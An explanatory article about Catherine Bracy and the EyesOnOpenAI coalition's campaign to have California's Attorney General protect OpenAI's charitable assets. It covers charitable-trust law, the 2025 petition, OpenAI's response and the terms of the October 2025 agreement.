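# Catherine Bracy and the EyesOnOpenAI campaign over OpenAI's charitable assets

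## Who Catherine Bracy is, and why OpenAI holds charitable assets

Catherine Bracy is the founder and chief executive of TechEquity, a California nonprofit that works on the economic effects of the technology industry, and the author of *World Eaters* (2025), a critique of venture capital. Since 2025 she has also spoken publicly for EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labor unions and foundations. The coalition wants California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built up as a charity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a business later. The law ties a charity's property to its charitable purpose, so the coalition argues that a large share of OpenAI, one of the world's most valuable companies, must serve the public. The coalition valued the nonprofit's assets at $180 billion at least in a May 2026 press release, Economic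 Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Other people led the campaign's first filings. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity head the list of signatures on the coalition's opening letter to Bonta, which the foundation published as *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets*. Their organizations also led the group of about 60 members behind the formal petition of April 9, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Bracy signed the last page of the petition, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), for "Tech Equity Collaborative", her organization's older name.

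Her role became more visible after that. She and Aguilar wrote *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025) for CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, and a year later addressed federal securities regulators in Fortune with *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). The coalition quotes her in its press releases. Heath introduced the two on The Verge's podcast Decoder (*The quest to keep OpenAI honest*) by saying that they "help run" EyesOnOpenAI, which is probably the fairest short description. One directory, the Civic Tech Field Guide, lists TechEquity as the coalition's parent organization. That fits poorly with the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, in which the foundation names LatinoProsperity as its co-chair.

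### From civic technology to TechEquity

Bracy spent most of the 2000s at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, where she became administrative director. She has described it as an optimistic time, when people in her circle expected the internet to widen access to culture, business and politics, and worried more about governments than about companies. She told the editor of Tech Policy Press in Hendrix (2025), *How Venture Capital Warps the World*, that she still thinks the internet can widen that access but now regards industry as the main force working against it.

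In 2011 she ran the Knight Foundation's News Challenge, a grant competition. She then joined Barack Obama's re-election campaign and directed its technology field office in San Francisco until November 2012. According to Code for America's *Catherine Bracy*, her job was to organize technologists who wanted to volunteer their skills. Code for America calls the office the first of its kind in American political history.

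Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into government work, hired her next, first as director of community organizing and later as senior director of partnerships and ecosystem. She was responsible for the Brigade program, a network of local volunteer groups. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's speaker biography, *Catherine Bracy*, it grew to more than 50,000 volunteers in over 80 American cities. She also founded Code for All, which links similar organizations abroad and had partners on six continents by November 2016 (Data & Society, 2016). These figures come from the kind of biographies that speakers and employers supply, so they are better evidence of what she worked on than of how much it achieved.

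Bracy left Code for America in 2016 to start the TechEquity Collaborative. Nonprofit Quarterly called her a co-founder in 2017, while later biographies call her the founder. The organization initially focused on whether the Bay Area's technology boom benefited the people who lived there, and it worked, in the words of RFK Human Rights, to mobilize "tech workers and companies to advocate for economic equity". By 2025 it had become a research and policy group focused on the state legislature. Bracy told Hendrix that it concentrates on housing and labor, which she considers the two biggest influences on an ordinary person's access to opportunity, and that most of its current work is advocacy on AI. It chose California because it believed that other states copy what California does.

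### The interview with Sam Altman

Bracy came to the subject of OpenAI while writing a book about venture capital. She noticed that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had both adopted unusual forms of governance, with the stated aim of keeping investors from steering the technology. She asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an interview. They had once worked together and then lost touch, she recalled in Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* (2026), and she expected him to be guarded. She told Hendrix that he was "very frank" and said OpenAI had chosen its structure to protect the technology, which he did not think investors should influence.

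Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) has a stronger version, in which Altman told Bracy that he would never let OpenAI go corporate. In that version he promised to keep OpenAI's structure rather than only explaining why it existed. Both versions rest on Bracy's memory of the conversation, but the weaker version at least matches what Altman was saying in public when OpenAI began. Asked in 2015 why the founders did not try to make a profit, he told Vanity Fair that "the misaligned incentives there would be suboptimal to the world as a whole".

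The interview probably took place in 2023, the year OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman. Bracy told Hendrix in the spring of 2025 that she thought it had taken place 18 months to two years earlier. She also told Vox that she saw the arrangement "come crashing down" a few months after the interview.

### What makes OpenAI's assets charitable

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation. Backers promised it $1 billion. It is unclear how much of that they gave, though Musk and OpenAI agree that he gave about $45 million in the first five years. The founders incorporated it in Delaware but set up its offices in California, where they registered it with the Attorney General's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017.

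The certificate of incorporation, which the petitioners quote, committed OpenAI to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the benefit of the public. Much of the later dispute concerns its statement that the corporation's property "is irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes and that no part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016. The journalist Kelsey Piper has quoted the mission it gave the tax authorities, which was to advance digital intelligence for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

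That application made OpenAI a 501(c)(3) organization, named for the section of the federal tax code that covers charities. Such an organization pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it must operate for its charitable purposes and must not pass its earnings to insiders. It may still charge for services, pay salaries and own a business, but it has no owners who could receive a surplus.

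State law adds a separate duty, the charitable trust. An organization set up for charitable purposes in California holds everything it owns in trust for those purposes; the petitioners cite *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 decision of the state's Supreme Court. The duty follows the value of an asset, so if a charity sells a building, it holds the proceeds in trust. The same reasoning applies to software, shares in a subsidiary and the power to appoint a company's directors, which is how a research laboratory with modest donations could come to hold charitable assets worth many billions of dollars. Property given for one purpose also stays bound to it if the board later changes the charity's mission, a rule for which the petition cites an earlier California case, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953).

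Under American law, the state attorney general normally enforces these duties on behalf of the public as a whole, and can investigate a charity, demand its records and take it to court. Members of the public usually cannot sue. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustee cheats them, but a charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite group (in OpenAI's case, humanity), so hardly anyone can show a loss that differs from everybody else's. Courts also worry that if any citizen could sue, charities would spend their money defending themselves against people who merely disliked their decisions.

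There are exceptions. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which the petitioners cite for the Attorney General's powers, the California Supreme Court also allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority. Musk, a founder and donor, brought a private lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta's office declined to join it, saying that it did not see how the action served the state's public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. But TechEquity and its partners were neither trustees of OpenAI nor donors with a claim of their own. Bracy told Vox that "a law is only as good as its enforcement", and their realistic course was to persuade the Attorney General, who could decline to act.

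### How the business outgrew the nonprofit

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power and staff they wanted. That March they created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff into it. Investors could buy stakes, but OpenAI capped their returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the partnership.

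That last feature made the arrangement lawful. A charity may place its work in a commercial company if it stays in charge and the company serves the mission. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners call the 2019 structure "questionable" but concede that it was "technically acceptable", and they quote three scholars of nonprofit law, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who found it "painstakingly structured" to protect the charity's status. The petitioners object to the share of profits left for the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion after the change and another $12 billion in later rounds. In return, by the petitioners' account, it was to receive 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its money and 49 percent after that, up to a limit of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit would receive 2 percent in the meantime. The contracts are not fully public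 and the petitioners took these numbers from press and investment commentary, so the exact split is less certain than the general point that investors would be paid ahead of the charity.

In 2020 the nonprofit also rewrote its purpose. The new certificate committed it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity", and dropped the earlier pledge to seek to release technology as open source. The petitioners regard this as an unlawful diversion of assets that OpenAI had acquired under the old wording, although they admit there are reasons to be wary of open-source AI.

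In November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman because, they said, he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They had the formal right to do so, but within days, threats from Microsoft and from OpenAI's employees, many of whom held a financial interest in the business, forced them to back down. The directors who had opposed Altman resigned, he returned as chief executive, and Microsoft received an observer seat on the reshaped board, which it gave up in July 2024 under scrutiny from antitrust regulators. OpenAI hired a law firm to examine the affair but did not publish the full findings. Even if the directors handled the dismissal badly or were wrong about Altman, the episode raises a legal problem, because a charity has little real control over its business if the investors and staff of that business can remove the charity's directors for exercising that control.

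OpenAI's need for money kept growing. It lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Investors put in $6.6 billion that October on the condition that their investment would turn into debt if the company did not become a for-profit business within two years. On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced its plan in a post. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes the post: "We have to become an enduring company." The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no special structure above it.

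A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests, which is a weaker duty than that of a charity's directors, who must put the mission first. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if the directors balance these interests badly, but the public cannot. Under the December plan, the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its position for shares, at a value that financial advisers would set, and hire staff to pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

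The nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with no authority over the technology it was set up to develop. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Bracy told Vox that her first reaction to the restructuring was disappointment, and her second was to ask what anyone could do about it. She and the other petitioners decided to turn to the Attorney General.

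## Petitioning the Attorney General, April to October 2025

The coalition later named EyesOnOpenAI began as a group of nonprofit leaders who had read the same news reports about OpenAI's plan to separate from its charity. They told Heath that they approached the matter mainly through the law on charitable assets, although they also worried about the technology's effects on society. Large foundations such as the California Endowment and the James Irvine Foundation signed the petition of April 9, 2025, alongside unions of teamsters, grocery workers and home-care workers and many smaller groups working on housing, civil rights and criminal justice. The San Francisco Foundation's press release, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, quotes Blackwell, Aguilar and two other coalition members, but not Bracy.

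Bloomberg Law described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. He was already investigating OpenAI. The petitioners applauded the investigation but wanted him to go further and sue.

### The legal case

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the petitioners had to explain why California's Attorney General had authority over it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal workings, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The San Francisco Foundation and the other petitioners left those matters to Delaware. To argue that California had authority over the charitable trust, they relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court limited the doctrine where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had always been headquartered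 in California and had built up its assets there. California's charities statute also covers out-of-state corporations that do business or hold property in the state for charitable purposes, and it lets the Attorney General make people testify under oath.

OpenAI did not concede the point but gave Bonta little reason to doubt it. On the day of the petition, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Musk that gave a San Francisco address as the nonprofit's principal place of business.

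The petitioners then alleged a series of breaches, starting with the 2019 restructuring. By then the nonprofit had received substantial donations (almost $50 million in 2018 alone), hired leading researchers and developed GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the petitioners, state law required OpenAI to notify the Attorney General of the transfer of its staff and work, and outsiders had seen no proper account of the nonprofit's share since. They asked Bonta to find out whether the directors had negotiated with investors at arm's length. Their evidence on this point is mostly that information is missing, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the charity lost anything.

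They had more evidence when they cited the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as proof that the board could not protect the assets. They added that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund with $175 million in commitments by May 2023. He gave up control of it in March 2024. They also wrote that the directors learned of the full release of GPT-2 from Twitter, but the article they cited is about the launch of ChatGPT.

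The complaint about open source rests on *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court ruled that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not spend the hospital's assets on medical clinics, however desirable, because its charter committed it to running a hospital. The petitioners applied the same reasoning to the deleted open-source pledge, and noted that OpenAI had dropped it shortly after its partnership with Microsoft began. But the original certificate committed OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which gave the directors a lot of discretion even before they changed it.

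The petitioners' most urgent complaint was about OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. They stressed that even an attorney general could not then hold the new public benefit corporation to its mission, because Delaware law allows only holders of a substantial block of shares to sue over the public benefit.

Finally, the petitioners said that OpenAI was breaking the conditions of its federal tax exemption by enriching investors. They cited a 1979 case in which the US Tax Court found that a nonprofit, despite its formal independence, was "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" around it. The Internal Revenue Service decides who keeps a tax exemption, so Bonta could use this argument as guidance but could not directly enforce the exemption's conditions.

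### What the petitioners asked for

The petitioners wanted an investigation with forensic accounting, followed by a lawsuit to halt the restructuring until OpenAI had accounted for everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. Next, they wanted an independent valuation that included the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI, since buyers normally pay extra for control. The valuation was to be at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and a group of investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. Altman had rejected that offer at once. OpenAI would then have to transfer the assets to charities with strong boards and no ties to its managers or investors.

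The coalition's press release gives a much larger figure, "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets. Investors had valued the whole company at that amount, which included the interests of Microsoft, other investors and employees, so it could not all belong to the charity. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had estimated in October 2024 that control alone was worth at least $30 billion. By September 2025 the coalition's representatives were telling Heath that nobody expected an independent charity to receive OpenAI's full value, which press reports then put at up to $500 billion.

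The coalition's demands did not require OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. Blackwell told KQED that the coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit" but wanted a proper accounting and an independent charity at the end. Bracy said on Decoder that she "would totally support them leaving" if OpenAI left the assets in the charitable sector.

### The model: California's health conversions

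The remedy comes from the 1990s, when regulators let several nonprofit health insurers in California become commercial companies. In return, the insurers had to transfer the value they had built up as charities to new charitable foundations.

Blue Cross of California was the biggest case. It moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Another insurer, Health Net, transferred its charitable assets to the California Wellness Foundation when it converted. The petition cited these conversions as precedent, and two of the foundations they created, the Endowment and the Wellness Foundation, signed it. Bracy also cited the precedent, telling Heath that the insurers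 had become very successful companies while the foundations continued to fund Californians' health.

Like Blue Cross, OpenAI grew as a tax-exempt charity and moved its work into a commercial subsidiary before anyone settled what the charity should get in return. The Blue Cross settlement shows that a company without much spare cash can pay in shares. At the petitioners' minimum of $97.4 billion, OpenAI's payment would have been about thirty times as large as Blue Cross's.

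The comparison is weaker on what the money is for. A foundation can pursue a health insurer's charitable purpose by paying for clinics and public health programs. OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that a particular technology benefits humanity, and the nonprofit's best means of doing that was its authority over the company building it. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law scholar whom the petitioners quote, asked on Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* whether philanthropy should "take their share of that money and go" or follow the purpose, which she called very clear. Bracy argued on *Decoder* that a nonprofit tied to one competitor cannot do much for the public anyway. The coalition's representatives suggested that an independent nonprofit could work across the industry, for instance by funding university research, worker training and publicly available computing power.

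OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that California has a specific statute on transfers of assets by nonprofits that run health facilities, but none for AI laboratories. The petitioners relied on the general law of charitable trusts, which applies to any charity but leaves more to the Attorney General's judgment. A bill in the state legislature, AB 501, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion. In April 2025 its sponsor replaced the text with provisions on aircraft liens, and her office told KQED that the original subject was complex and needed more time.

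### OpenAI's change of plan and its reply

On May 5, 2025, less than four weeks after the petition, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' profits. Ten days later, two of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained the letter and published an analysis of it, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

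The lawyers used the new plan to dismiss much of the petition. They said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and that without a conversion the health cases were irrelevant. Lovely noted that when the petitioners wrote, OpenAI was publicly understood to be planning to end that control. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit alone would appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them at any time, and a sale or change of mission would require its consent.

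That only partly met the petitioners' most urgent complaint. The existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The new corporation's directors would only have to balance the two, and the nonprofit's power to dismiss them would not change that. Not For Private Gain, a separate group of advocates that had also written to the two attorneys general in April, had listed six safeguards in the old structure. It found that the new plan would abolish one, the profit caps, and still put the other five at risk.

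Much of the letter is about money. GPT-3, from 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018, and OpenAI argued that donations could never have paid for such growth. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion. The lawyers added that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares. Lovely thought this contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, though both could be true if enough other investors were willing. OpenAI certainly needed capital, which explains why it wanted a conventional company. Blackwell and Bracy were willing to accept one, but the need for capital doesn't determine how much of that company belonged to the charity.

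The lawyers said that the nonprofit had received fair value for the assets it transferred in 2019. According to them, an independent valuer had priced the assets, and the nonprofit took an equity stake worth that amount as well as its right to any profits above the investors' caps. The letter gives neither the price nor the valuer's name. The lawyers also said that OpenAI had reported the change to the Attorney General, but the document they cite is an annual registration report from November 2020, about twenty months after the change. They did not answer the complaint about open source.

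The lawyers were indignant that the petitioners, in their account of November 2023, had written that employees who backed Altman had enormous financial stakes in OpenAI's profits. They said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim" that money had motivated the employees. A former employee who had signed the staff letter for Altman told Lovely that the lawyers' denial was "a blatant lie". Employees were about to sell shares to outside investors at the time, and some, including the former employee, had millions of dollars at stake. This is one anonymous person's account, but the planned share sale gives the petitioners' suspicion some support.

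When discussing tax, OpenAI compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The example shows that a charity may own a profitable business, but it is less helpful in answering the petitioners' complaint, because Mozilla's company has no outside shareholders who could take most of the profits.

The lawyers also rejected the demand for a valuation, arguing that control was not changing hands and that Musk's offer was a sham. Their point about the offer was fair, since Musk ran a competitor and had reason to make OpenAI's restructuring expensive. But they wrote in the same letter that the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for shares in the new corporation. Those interests included everything above the profit caps, and someone had to value them regardless of who controlled the company.

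The letter mentions Musk nearly twenty times, by Lovely's count. The lawyers wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Aguilar forwarded the letter to Lovely and complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk" while also sending coalition members friendly emails about partnership. The petitioners' arguments did overlap with Musk's, and they had invited the comparison by using his bid as their minimum price. Musk's lawyer also encouraged it by telling Reuters that the coalition had joined Musk in urging a stop to the transition, as Tong reported. But similar arguments are weak evidence of a common backer, and there is no stronger evidence in the letter.

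In its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, for communications about their organizing and funding, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, O'Leary defended the subpoenas as a way to expose conflicts of interest. Members of the coalition saw them as intimidation.

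### Who changed OpenAI's mind

Bonta's deputy Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, four months before the coalition's petition, to ask about its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and any transfers. Public Citizen had been urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate since soon after Altman's dismissal in 2023. Meta wrote to Bonta in December 2024 to oppose the conversion, and Musk had already sued. The Markup named all three when it reported on the inquiry in January 2025 and did not mention the coalition. The headline of Bracy and Aguilar's 2026 Fortune article began "We got California to intervene", but the dates do not support that if it means the coalition started the inquiry. The petitioners attributed the investigation to concerns raised "by ourselves and others".

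The coalition has a better claim to have influenced the May 2025 decision, but many others can make the same claim. Former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case and, two weeks after the petition, appealed to Bonta. OpenAI said its board decided after consulting civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered most. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed approval from both states and had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A delay by either attorney general could therefore have endangered that money.

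Heath suggested on Decoder that opposition from the coalition, and from a commission of nonprofit leaders whom OpenAI had appointed as advisers, had forced the retreat. Bracy replied that the commission had reported after the decision, and she did not claim credit for the coalition either. She suspected, but said she did not know, that Bonta's office had told OpenAI it would have to leave assets behind if it converted, and that OpenAI kept what she called a "Potemkin nonprofit" to avoid doing so. If she was right, the pressure over charitable assets did influence OpenAI, but led it away from the independent charity that the coalition wanted.

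Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Not For Private Gain, later credited both public pressure and the attorneys general in an interview on 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Whitmer had helped apply that pressure, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI's behavior is stronger evidence, because the company evidently thought the petitioners could influence Bonta. It contacted every petitioner through its commission and recruited Robert Ross as an adviser. Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, had helped lead the conversion that created the endowment.

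### From May to October

The coalition met Bonta in May and sent him another letter in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The coalition also met OpenAI's team soon after the company changed its plan. Aguilar recalled on Decoder that the team would not answer many of the coalition's questions and that it said it did not have the answers.

In July Bracy and Aguilar argued in CalMatters that the new plan was not a victory for the public. They pointed to OpenAI's purchase of io, a hardware company founded by former Apple executives and the iPhone designer Jony Ive, for nearly $6.5 billion. They wrote that such deals oblige OpenAI to sell stakes, which erodes the nonprofit's control. New shares would reduce the nonprofit's portion of the company's value, but it is less clear that they would weaken its control, because OpenAI had promised the nonprofit the sole right to appoint directors,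 apparently regardless of its shareholding.

The article also revised the coalition's demands. In April the petitioners had wanted all the charitable assets to go to independent organizations. Now that the nonprofit was staying, Bracy and Aguilar asked for its board to become truly independent and keep oversight of OpenAI, and for every asset unrelated to governance to go to a new charity. This fixed part of the weakness in the health analogy, since the public would no longer have to choose between money and control. The new demands also required more of OpenAI, which would have to give up assets and accept a stricter supervisor.

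On August 4 the coalition, which had just adopted the name EyesOnOpenAI, published an open letter with Not For Private Gain and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. According to Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel helped lead Not For Private Gain, more than 100 people and groups signed it, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and nine former OpenAI team members. The signatories asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether it would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, whether board members stood to gain financially, and what would happen to the profit caps and to control of artificial general intelligence. The coalition's own petition had focused on who owned the assets, and the letter brought it allies who cared mainly about who would govern the technology.

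A month later, Bracy said on Decoder that she could not understand why SoftBank and other investors would put in billions if a nonprofit board could still place the mission above their profits, even if that took the company "to zero". She wondered whether OpenAI had privately assured them that the board would never use its power. She had no evidence of such a promise, and Lovely had already suggested a simpler explanation, that the new corporation's directors would have to consider shareholders' interests and that investors are familiar with a parent that hires and fires directors. SoftBank's finance chief had said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed".

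The coalition kept meeting Bonta's office, but Aguilar told Heath that officials there "say very little". *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, met OpenAI and wrote to its board that the restructuring was still "subject to review". Much of the letter was about the safety of children who use chatbots, which the petition had not mentioned, and it cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to recent suicides. On October 27 Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI and let the restructuring go ahead.

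## Checking the 2025 agreement against what the coalition asked for

The 2025 agreement let OpenAI's business become a public benefit corporation under the control of the OpenAI Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the agreement in six pages, mostly about who governs the company. It gives no figure for the value of the charity's assets or for the Foundation's share of the business.

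The coalition's initial concern was OpenAI's charitable assets. The first three demands below come from the April 2025 petition, which Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025) summarizes. Bracy and Aguilar added the fourth in July.

| What the coalition asked for | What the agreement provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to the restructuring until OpenAI accounts for its charitable assets | The Attorney General "shall not object", on certain conditions (clause 22) | Not met |
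| An independent valuation | No valuation; Bonta relies on OpenAI's assurance that the terms are financially fair (clauses 22 and 28) | Not met |
| Transfer of the assets to independent charities | No transfer; the Foundation keeps its assets and must use them for its charitable purpose (clause 6) | Not met |
| An independent nonprofit in control of the business | The Foundation appoints the company's directors (2), must approve major changes (7), oversees safety (8 to 11) and gets one more director of its own (14) | Partly met |

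### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock. Under clause 2, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or the governance guidelines, sell the business or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. The company also needs that approval to issue most new shares that would carry a vote on directors, or to change its charter or bylaws in ways that would hurt the Class N holder in particular.

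Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote, and they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent could not block a removal, but about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in Fortune that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. That is mostly right, but a sale would make it easier for investors to remove directors who put the mission first.

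These rights last only as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and clause 2 lets its board give the stock up. Clause 19 offers some protection by requiring the Foundation to notify the Attorney General at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Surrendering the stock is not on that list, though it would presumably count as a change of control. The Attorney General can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but he cannot veto the decision.

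Clause 8 is probably the most valuable concession. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they only have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not clearly covering decisions such as lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) added that OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security issues.

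The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces this rule. Clauses 9 to 11 give it an effective right of approval over what the company does about safety, and it can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, that it had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, although OpenAI has not explained when or why it did so. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff.

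The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to add a second. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors were then not on the company's board.

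Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap was less serious than it looks. He pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that directors owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the nonprofit, and that the attorneys general can enforce it. But an attorney general would have to show that directors had neglected the mission for the company's sake, and most of the evidence would be in private board discussions. If the board had more outsiders, protecting the mission would depend less on proving such neglect afterward.

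### Bonta's defense and the first reactions

Bonta defended the deal in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying his office had "secured concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that OpenAI would prioritize safety and stay in California. Jennings announced similar terms for Delaware the same day. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

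The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business and most of the attorneys general's authority over it. Not For Private Gain therefore called the 2025 agreement a substantial improvement. But the agreement was a loss compared with the structure OpenAI already had. The nonprofit had managed the whole business, the mission had come before profit in every decision, and OpenAI had reserved artificial general intelligence for the nonprofit to govern. The Foundation no longer has the right to govern that technology, except through its powers over safety and the choice of directors.

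The coalition commended Bonta for listening and for his commitment to enforcing directors' duties, but remained concerned about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation, according to the San Francisco Foundation. Two of its members were blunter in a CalMatters story that LAist republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Aguilar said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the business it was meant to oversee. Bracy gave her verdict the following spring, in a press release about a new letter from the coalition to Bonta.

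### Whether the exchange was fair

The restructuring gave the Foundation about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. The same share would be worth $222 billion at $852 billion, a valuation commonly cited in 2026, and $260 billion at $1 trillion, which Aguilar and Bracy considered possible for a public share offering. Both figures assume that the Foundation still has its full 26 percent. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion, less than 24 percent of $852 billion. New shares sold to investors since the restructuring could explain the difference.

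All of these figures are well above the petitioners' minimum of $97.4 billion, but that does not show that the Foundation got a fair price, partly because OpenAI's value had risen so much in the meantime. When the petitioners chose their minimum, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the minimum was about 32 percent of the company's value. By October 2025, 32 percent of the company was worth about $160 billion. OpenAI can reasonably respond that the minimum came from Musk's bid, which was for control as well as a financial stake, and that the Foundation kept much of its control in addition to the shares.

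More importantly, the Foundation gave up its right to everything above the caps that the old structure placed on investors' returns. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V and the caps add up to C. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received roughly V minus C once investors had reached their caps. Under the new one, it receives 0.26 times V, so the old arrangement is better for the charity whenever V is more than about 1.35 times C. This comparison leaves out the nonprofit's small ordinary stake, reportedly about 2 percent, and the fact that money paid sooner is worth more.

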